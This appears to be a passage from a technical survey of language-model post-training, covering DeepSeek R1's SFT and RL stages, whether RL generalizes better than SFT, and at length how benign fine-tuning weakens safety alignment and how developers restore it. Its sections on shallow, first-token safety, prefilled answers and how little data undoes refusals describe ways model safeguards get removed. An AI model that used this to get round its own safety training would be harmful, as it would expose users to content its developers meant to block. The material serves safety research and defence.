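The Chinese company DeepSeek skipped SFT when it trained R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and applied RL directly to a base model. It suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. The rewards depended only on whether the final answer was correct and whether the output had the required format. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and the model began to check its work and try other approaches, although no demonstrations had taught it to do so.

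DeepSeek's R1-Zero was hard to read, mixed English and Chinese within one trace, and did poorly at writing and general questions. For the finished R1, DeepSeek used SFT twice. The first round used a few thousand demonstrations of readable, conversational reasoning. DeepSeek then applied RL with an extra reward for keeping to one language. The reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because it made the reasoning easier to read.

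DeepSeek then used rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers and the developer keeps the best. It combined the selected answers with demonstrations of writing and other tasks that need little reasoning, for a total of about 800,000 samples according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), and used them for a second SFT stage. A final round of RL covered helpfulness and harmlessness as well as reasoning. The first SFT stage gave RL a readable starting point, while the second preserved reasoning that RL had produced and broadened what the model could do.

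DeepSeek also used R1 as a teacher for several smaller models, which outperformed their original instruction-tuned versions. R1's traces have since spread well beyond these models, and at least four of the 17 datasets used to train Rufus-Air contain some. Other models can therefore learn through SFT a way of reasoning that one model developed through RL, which makes it hard to say in general whether SFT or RL is better.

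### Whether SFT memorizes and RL generalizes

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) found in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* that reinforcement learning generalized better than supervised fine-tuning, at least on tasks with changing rules. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that reads text and images, on one version of a rule and tested it on another version stated in the prompt.

One task was a card game in which the model must combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. With the cards 2, 4, 6 and a king, 10 + 6 + 4 × 2 makes 24 under the training rule. The same formula makes 27 under the test rule, so the model has to find another, such as 13 × 2 − 6 + 4. The other task was finding the way through city streets, where the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right".

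The table gives results under the unfamiliar rule, as the percentage of games won or of navigation steps taken correctly.

| Task | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

RL improved every score, while SFT lowered them all. SFT's drop in navigation from 80.8 to 1.3 percent is too large to be noise. The model could already follow the unfamiliar rule before this training, as the 80.8 percent score shows, so the drop is at least partly forgetting. The score probably fell because the model kept answering "north" when the prompt required "left". Every demonstration used compass directions, so the model could reduce its loss without using that part of the prompt.

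The title of Chu and colleagues' paper, "SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes," is broader than its evidence. FLAN improved at tasks outside its training because its demonstrations covered many tasks and the instruction determined which one to do. Chu and colleagues used only one rule in SFT, with no other rule to contrast it with. But the RL model also trained on only one rule and still improved under the other, so a lack of variety cannot fully explain why SFT did not generalize. The RL model also had the advantages of some earlier SFT and a program that flagged wrong answers during RL and let it try again.

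A later paper on models that take images as input, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), looks for the explanation in the data and proposes filtering SFT examples to narrow the gap. It also cites earlier work in which small models learned to reason better from a strong teacher's answers than from RL. Filtering is a plausible explanation because RL developers already filter heavily. In its reasoning stage, Amazon's team dropped problems that the model solved more than 80 percent of the time or never solved. SFT data usually isn't filtered by the model's own results. Selection can help SFT too. Removing about half of the candidate examples for ZGCM-1 raised the average on six tests from 67.8 to 68.8, though some individual scores fell.

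The loss itself offers another explanation. Jiang and colleagues show that SFT is mathematically a special case of RL. If $y^*$ is the target answer and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to an answer $y$, the SFT update points in the direction

$$\nabla \log \pi(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}\{y = y^*\}}{\pi(y \mid x)}\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

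The right-hand side is an RL update in which the fraction is the reward. Any answer other than the target gets a reward of zero, even if it is correct. The target gets a reward of 2 if the model gives it a probability of 0.5, and 1,000 if the probability is 0.001. SFT therefore updates the model most strongly, relative to how often the model would produce the answer, on demonstrations that are least like the model's own writing.

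A method called DFT multiplies each token's loss by the token's probability to remove this imbalance and improve generalization. However, this also weakens training on unfamiliar tokens, which may contain the new fact the developer wanted to teach. HuatuoGPT-3's developers removed a similar factor for that reason. Which approach works better depends on whether the demonstrations mostly bring out existing skills or add something new.

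### What SFT still does before RL

RL needs at least an occasional success. If a model writes 16 answers to a problem and all of them fail, none scores above the group's average, so the model learns nothing from the problem. When the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1 - p)^{16}$$

If a model has a 0.1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that at least one of 16 independent attempts succeeds is only 1.6 percent. If SFT raises the success rate to 5 percent, that chance rises to 56 percent. This helps explain why DeepSeek could do without SFT for R1-Zero, whose base model already solved 15.6 percent of AIME problems.

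A correct answer earns no reward in RL if the checking program cannot find it. Chu and colleagues found that SFT helped RL by stabilising the format of the model's output. Amazon's team relied on SFT to set the layout of reasoning and tool calls for all seven later stages.

Because SFT uses teacher forcing, it still does not directly correct the mistakes a model makes on its own. Jiang and colleagues compare SFT to behaviour cloning, an older way of training a system to copy an expert's actions, in which one error also tends to lead to others.

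Long tasks make the problem worse. After its search training, Rufus-Air took about 75 turns with tools per question on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. If a model had a 1 percent chance of an unrecoverable mistake at each turn, it would get through all 75 only 47 percent of the time. Demonstrations of recovery help, but they contain the errors of a teacher or an earlier model. Motif's carefully collected corrections, for example, came from a preliminary model, and the final model may fail in different places. JD.com's DPO stage gets closer to the model's own errors by using bad answers that its SFT model wrote as the rejected half of each pair.

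On-policy distillation, which both NVIDIA and Motif use, goes further. The student writes an answer, and a teacher model scores each token of it. In the version that Yang and colleagues describe, the training signal for the token $y_t$ is

$$a_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose the student begins an answer about the notice period with "Two", to which it assigns a probability of 0.6 and the teacher only 0.05. The signal is −2.5, so training makes "Two" less likely. If the student instead writes "Four", with a probability of 0.3 against the teacher's 0.9, the signal is +1.1, so training makes "Four" more likely. This method gives a signal for every token the student wrote, whereas ordinary RL gives one reward for the whole answer.

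NVIDIA's teachers were earlier versions of the same model. The mathematics teacher was the version that had only been through SFT, because some of the later RL tended to shorten reasoning traces and weaken performance in mathematics. On a test of difficult user requests, distillation raised the model's score from 71.5 to 85.5 in 52 steps, while RL from human preferences reached 80.7 after 160 steps. But distillation cannot correct a mistake that the teacher shares. If the teacher had also learned that the notice period was two months, it would give "Two" a high probability, and the student would keep the mistake.

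## How later fine-tuning weakens safety

The teams behind models such as Motif 3 control every stage of training, so they can train for safety again after SFT. Many other developers fine-tune someone else's finished assistant on their own examples, which seldom include harmful requests. For example, a letting agency might fine-tune a safety-tuned model on 2,000 of its letters to tenants. Even if none of the letters mentions cutting off a tenant's heating, the fine-tuned model might explain how to do it when the original would have refused.

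Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured this effect in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat. They fine-tuned each model for one pass through ordinary instruction data, gave it 330 harmful instructions, and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5 for harm. After training on Alpaca's data, the share of answers with the worst grade rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Training on Dolly, a dataset of instructions and answers written by people, raised it to 23.9 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 12.1 percent for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

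Larger learning rates and smaller batches than the official settings generally weakened safety further, but extra passes through the data did not always do so. Safety was consistently weaker in some categories, including malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning, perhaps because the original safety data covered them less well.

### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, proposed that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat started its answers to 96 percent of harmful test requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Once an answer has started that way, even a model without safety training usually continues safely, because pretraining text contains many refusals and help rarely follows them. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent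 of the requests, but to only 2.1 percent when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot".

Safety training can therefore take a shortcut. If $h_1$ is the first token of a harmful answer and $h_{>1}$ is the rest, the probability of the whole answer to a request $x$ is

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Suppose a model starts a harmful answer with probability 0.5 and, once it has started, completes it with probability 0.2, so the full answer has a probability of 0.1. Cutting the first probability to 0.0001 makes the answer 5,000 times less likely but leaves the second unchanged. Ordinary safety demonstrations do little to change the second probability, because people don't write answers that start to help with a crime and then refuse. RL also does little to change it, because once a model reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever writes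 the harmful continuations that a low reward would discourage.

The researchers compared the next-token probabilities of chat models and their base models along the text of harmful answers. The two differed far more over the first few tokens than later on, much as Lin and colleagues had found for ordinary answers. Later fine-tuning therefore only has to change back the probabilities of a few tokens, and the answers in most ordinary demonstrations start by helping the user. The researchers measured this mainly through deliberate attempts to remove a model's safety training, which need far less data than the training itself.

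Later work mostly accepts this finding but doesn't treat it as the whole explanation. *ShallowDefend* (2026) builds a defence on it, replacing the stock refusal with a written assessment and a decision that controls the rest of the answer. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews other proposed causes. Some researchers have found that safety depends on a small share of the weights, and others attribute the weakening to the influence of the much larger pretraining data or to the similarity between the new data and the safety data. Several of these explanations could be true at once.

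### Recognising harm without refusing it

A model that has stopped refusing may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still represent the difference internally without acting on it. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested this on 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. They trained simple classifiers to tell harmful from harmless requests using each original model's internal state, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions.

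At the last token of the user's request, the classifiers worked about as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 92 percent of harmful requests. But a few tokens later, at the end of the chat template, just before the model starts its answer, they missed a median of 39 percent of harmful requests in the versions that now refused less. The more a version complied with harmful requests, the closer its internal representations of those requests had moved to those of harmless ones.

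This fits the first-tokens explanation, since the state at the end of the template produces the first token of the answer. It also makes simple forgetting an unlikely cause. However, the classifiers show only that the information is present, and the model may not use it.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, reached a similar conclusion by tracking refusal and compliance words through a model's layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the signal for refusal still grew towards the output, but the signal for compliance grew earlier and ended higher. Swapping internal states between the safe and fine-tuned models had the largest effect in the final layer. In the worst case, the share of harmful answers rose from near zero to 85.7 percent after 100 examples, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10 percent.

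These results also count against an earlier explanation, that a few unusual training examples that conflict with safety cause most of the harm. Fine-tuning weakened safety to a similar degree whether the examples were chosen at random, for high conflict or for low conflict, so a developer cannot rely on filtering out a few bad ones.

The model's internal signal of harmfulness persists even partway through a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn at different points in answers, and found that the model's internal state at the marker separated harmful from harmless text more clearly when the marker came later.

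### How much safety newer models lose

The type of training data makes a large difference to how much fine-tuning weakens safety. Cao and colleagues trained on only 1,600 examples at a time, from three sets of general instructions (Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca) and two sets of narrower questions (GSM8K mathematics and MedQA medicine). The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each of four of their models complied with. The ranges cover different datasets and random seeds.

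| Model | Before | Instructions, LoRA | Mathematics or medicine, LoRA | Instructions, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 34.0–59.0 | 0.3–1.4 | 53.5–84.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 23.3–33.7 | 1.4–3.8 | 40.6–70.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1 | 13.2–21.9 | 0.3–1.0 | Not tested |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3 | 46.2–91.7 | 21.9–28.1 | Not tested |

One likely reason is that harmful requests look more like general instructions than like word problems, so learned compliance spreads to them, much as learned refusals spread to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. One exception is OLMo-2-13B, another of the eight models, where training on GSM8K raised compliance by 23 to 35 points. Repeating the same training with a different random seed changed compliance by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26, so a safe result from one run does not guarantee a safe result from the next.

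Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, measured smaller losses from domain adaptation. The study used LoRA to train three small models on up to 15,000 examples from healthcare, law or finance, then gave them 200 harmful requests. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, had refused none of them to begin with. These are the percentages that the other two models did not refuse, averaged over three runs:

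| Training | Gemma-2 2B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Healthcare | 11.8 | 13.3 |
| Law | 2.2 | 10.2 |
| Finance | 4.3 | 11.2 |

Gemma's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, also fell from 53.1 percent to 46.2 percent after healthcare training and to 47.5 percent after finance training. Llama's accuracy rose by about 2 points after law or finance training, so safety and truthfulness can move in different directions.

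The first version of the study reported that Llama failed to refuse 70 percent of harmful requests after legal training. The program used to detect refusals searched for phrases such as "I can't" but missed those written with a curly apostrophe. Correcting this reduced the figure to 10 percent. The corrected method still counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a failure, even if the answer contains no usable harmful information.

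Training for reasoning can also weaken safety, though the evidence is less direct. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) compared VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model, with Qwen2.5-3B, the model it was trained from. With reasoning traces included in the evaluation, 15.4 percent of VibeThinker's responses were unsafe, compared with 10.5 percent of Qwen's.

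They also tested OLMo 3 7B at its released training stages. On the AILuminate safety test, the ordinary assistant gave unsafe answers to 4.8 percent of prompts just after SFT and 9.8 percent after the later preference training and RL. For the reasoning version, the rate rose from 13.8 to 15.3 percent. The two versions had different training data, so the difference between them may not come from reasoning. A separate comparison isolated the effect of reasoning at the time of use by turning on Qwen3's thinking mode without changing the weights. This raised the rate of unsafe answers by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points across four model sizes, although the smallest increase was not statistically significant.

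### Fewer refusals of every kind

A model that refuses fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning may be refusing fewer requests in general. Heimann and Jacob measured both effects after fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 2,000 GSM8K problems. They were testing whether their group-balanced loss, which gives each group of tokens an equal share of the weight, protects safety as well as helping to teach facts. The groups were the final answer, about 5 percent of the tokens, and the worked solution before it.

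The refusal tests used 420 harmful prompts and 350 harmless ones, most of which came from XSTest. The table gives average percentages over five runs. The middle setting moves less weight to the final answer than balancing the groups equally would, and the last setting moves more.

| Share of loss weight on the final answer | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
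| Before fine-tuning | 95.5 | 19.8 | 58.2 |
| 5% (plain SFT) | 81.0 | 7.3 | 68.4 |
| 19% | 82.9 | 7.8 | 67.8 |
| 50% (balanced) | 85.7 | 10.2 | 67.4 |
| 81% | 89.2 | 11.3 | 64.8 |

Plain SFT lowered refusals of harmful prompts by 14.5 points. Balancing, which moves more weight to the final answer, prevented about a third of that drop. The benefit appeared in all five runs (p ≈ 0.036), and accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of plain SFT. Moving still more weight to the final answer preserved more refusals but lowered accuracy by 3.6 points compared with plain SFT.

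False refusals fell by almost as much as correct ones, from 19.8 to 7.3 percent. The gap between the two refusal rates, a rough measure of how well the model separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, narrowed only from 75.7 to 73.7 percentage points. The model had therefore mostly become less likely to refuse prompts of either kind. This is still dangerous, since it failed to refuse nearly a fifth of the harmful prompts, but it also has some benefit for a developer who wants fewer false refusals.

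Balancing may help because the worked solution comes first, so giving it a smaller share of the weight makes training change the opening tokens less, and a refusal would start there. The method is unlikely to help with data such as Alpaca's, where the useful content makes up most of the answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct kept refusing 97.8 percent of harmful prompts after training on GSM8K, but only 49.6 percent after training on Alpaca.

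### Making the original safety training deeper

The developer of the original model can prepare it for later fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues did this in 2024 by training on what they call safety recovery examples, in which an answer to a harmful request starts to comply and then switches to a refusal. The loss covers only the refusal. These examples look unnatural, but they lower the second factor in the formula above, which ordinary safety demonstrations do not change.

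The team trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 of these examples together with ordinary Alpaca requests, paired with the model's own answers to preserve its normal behaviour. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the original model gave a harmful response 42.1 percent of the time and the new one 2.8 percent. The model's win rate on ordinary requests fell slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5 percent. The new model also lost less safety than the original when the team fine-tuned it on harmless data. This remedy is of little use to a customer who receives the model only after its safety training.

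### Mixing safety examples back in

Anyone who controls the fine-tuning data can add safety demonstrations to it. In the 2023 experiments, Qi and colleagues mixed some of Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples into Alpaca's data before fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo. Before fine-tuning, 5.5 percent of the model's answers to harmful instructions received the worst grade. Fine-tuning on Alpaca's data alone raised this to 31.8 percent, while including 250, 500 or 1,000 safety examples reduced it to 21.8, 19.7 or 22.1 percent. The model was still far less safe than before fine-tuning, and adding more than 250 examples made little difference.

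Adding the wrong safety examples can weaken safety further. Paramkusham mixed the domain data with answers that people had preferred in a public dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. Across Gemma and Llama, this raised the rate of answers without a refusal by an average of 9.6 percentage points over domain training alone, and by 44.7 points for Gemma in healthcare. Most of the preferred answers were simply helpful, so they trained the model to comply. Training Gemma on these answers alone raised its non-refusal rate from 1.5 to 24.5 percent. In law and finance, the mixed runs also used over four times as much domain data as the domain-only runs, but in healthcare both used the same amount.

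Developers therefore need demonstrations that actually handle harmful requests, together with matched harmless ones. Writing them is cheap compared with most domain data.

### Keeping a safety prompt

Another remedy changes the prompt template instead of the training data. Latif and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Lyu and colleagues called "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing", in which developers fine-tune a model without a safety prompt and add one when the model is in use. Because fine-tuning never pairs the safety prompt with ordinary compliant answers, it is less likely to weaken the prompt's effect.

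Adding a safety prompt uses only a few extra tokens per request, but the developer has to control the prompt. People who download an open-weight model can leave it out. A safety prompt can also cause false refusals, as it did for Mistral on XSTest.

Guo and colleagues found that starting answers with a fixed refusal-style phrase cut the harmful answer rate by 50 percent without changing the weights. A developer could not start every answer that way, but the result supports the idea that the fine-tuned model keeps much of its ability to refuse.

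### Constraining the update

If the first few tokens matter most, a developer can limit how far fine-tuning changes them. Qi and colleagues do this by multiplying each token's update by

$$w = \frac{2}{1 + (p/p_0)^{\beta}}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model now gives to the target token, $p_0$ is the probability that the original model gave it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the limit. At the start of training $p = p_0$, so $w = 1$ and the update is the same as in ordinary SFT. Suppose training has raised a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.1. For the second to fifth tokens of an answer, the team set $\beta = 2$, which cuts the update to 2 percent of its normal size. After the fifth token they set $\beta = 0.1$, and the update keeps 89 percent of its size. The first token has a limit between the two.

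These are the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which gave harmful answers to 1.5 percent of the test requests before fine-tuning:

| Training task | Harmful answers, plain SFT | Harmful answers, constrained | Task score, plain SFT | Task score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

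The constraint prevented most of the damage on the first two tasks with little loss of task performance. In mathematics, plain SFT did little damage, and the constraint reduced the gain in accuracy by about a quarter. Gemma 1.1 7B, the other model in the experiment, lost almost no safety under plain SFT, so the evidence that the method works on harmless data comes mainly from one model. The method also requires the original model's probabilities for every training answer and access to the loss. Qi and colleagues suggest that providers could build it into their fine-tuning services.

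A simpler constraint is to train fewer weights, as LoRA does. In Cao and colleagues' comparison, LoRA weakened safety less than full fine-tuning, but Llama-3.1-8B still complied with at least a third of harmful requests after LoRA fine-tuning on instruction data. Guo and colleagues tested LoRA and ASAM, a training method for finding weights where small changes have little effect. Both reduced the early loss of safety, but they protected it less as the amount of fine-tuning data grew.

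### Repairing the model afterwards

Because much of the original distinction survives, repairing a model's safety can take little data. Guo and colleagues report that a few safety examples can restore refusals. Latif and colleagues repaired VibeThinker-3B with only 30 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. Their method makes 30 slightly altered copies of the model at each step, scores the copies' answers, and moves the weights towards the alterations that scored best. Another term pulls the weights back towards their starting values to protect the model's other abilities. They also add a safety prompt during training, which makes good answers more common, and remove it for testing.

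The repair, which used thirty prompts, cut VibeThinker's rate of unsafe responses from 15.4 to 9.9 percent, slightly below that of the Qwen model it came from. Accuracy on 200 mathematics problems hardly changed (93.0 percent before and 92.5 after). Without the pull towards the starting weights, the unsafe rate fell only to 13.8 percent, which could be due to chance. The repair still took a lot of computation, because the model wrote 90,000 answers during training and another model had to judge them. The result comes from one training run, with the same judge in training and testing, and the researchers did not test separately for false refusals.

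In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) avoid retraining. They compare the original safe model's internal states on different kinds of prompt to find a direction associated with safety, then turn that direction into a small add-on to the weights. The same add-on works on many models fine-tuned from that original, and an operator can remove it. The method requires access to both the original model and the fine-tuned weights.

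Eight public models derived from Llama-3.2-1B scored on average 4.9 points lower on safety than the official instruction-tuned version, and the add-on raised their average by 8.5 points with little change in false refusals or general ability. The 4.9-point gap overstates the effect of ordinary fine-tuning because the eight include the untuned base model and a model altered to refuse less. Excluding only the base model reduces the gap to 3.1 points. Results were less favourable for Qwen3-1.7B, where average safety had not fallen before the add-on was applied, and safety gains came with more false refusals and a greater loss of general ability.

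Other repairs have had little effect. Paramkusham tried DPO after domain training, but the model barely learned to distinguish the preferred answers from the rejected ones, and its refusals did not change. Attaching a separately trained safety add-on to the domain model did not improve refusals on average, and it lowered Gemma's TruthfulQA score by a further 4 points. The add-on was trained on the same mostly helpful conversations that had made Gemma less safe when mixed into its training data.
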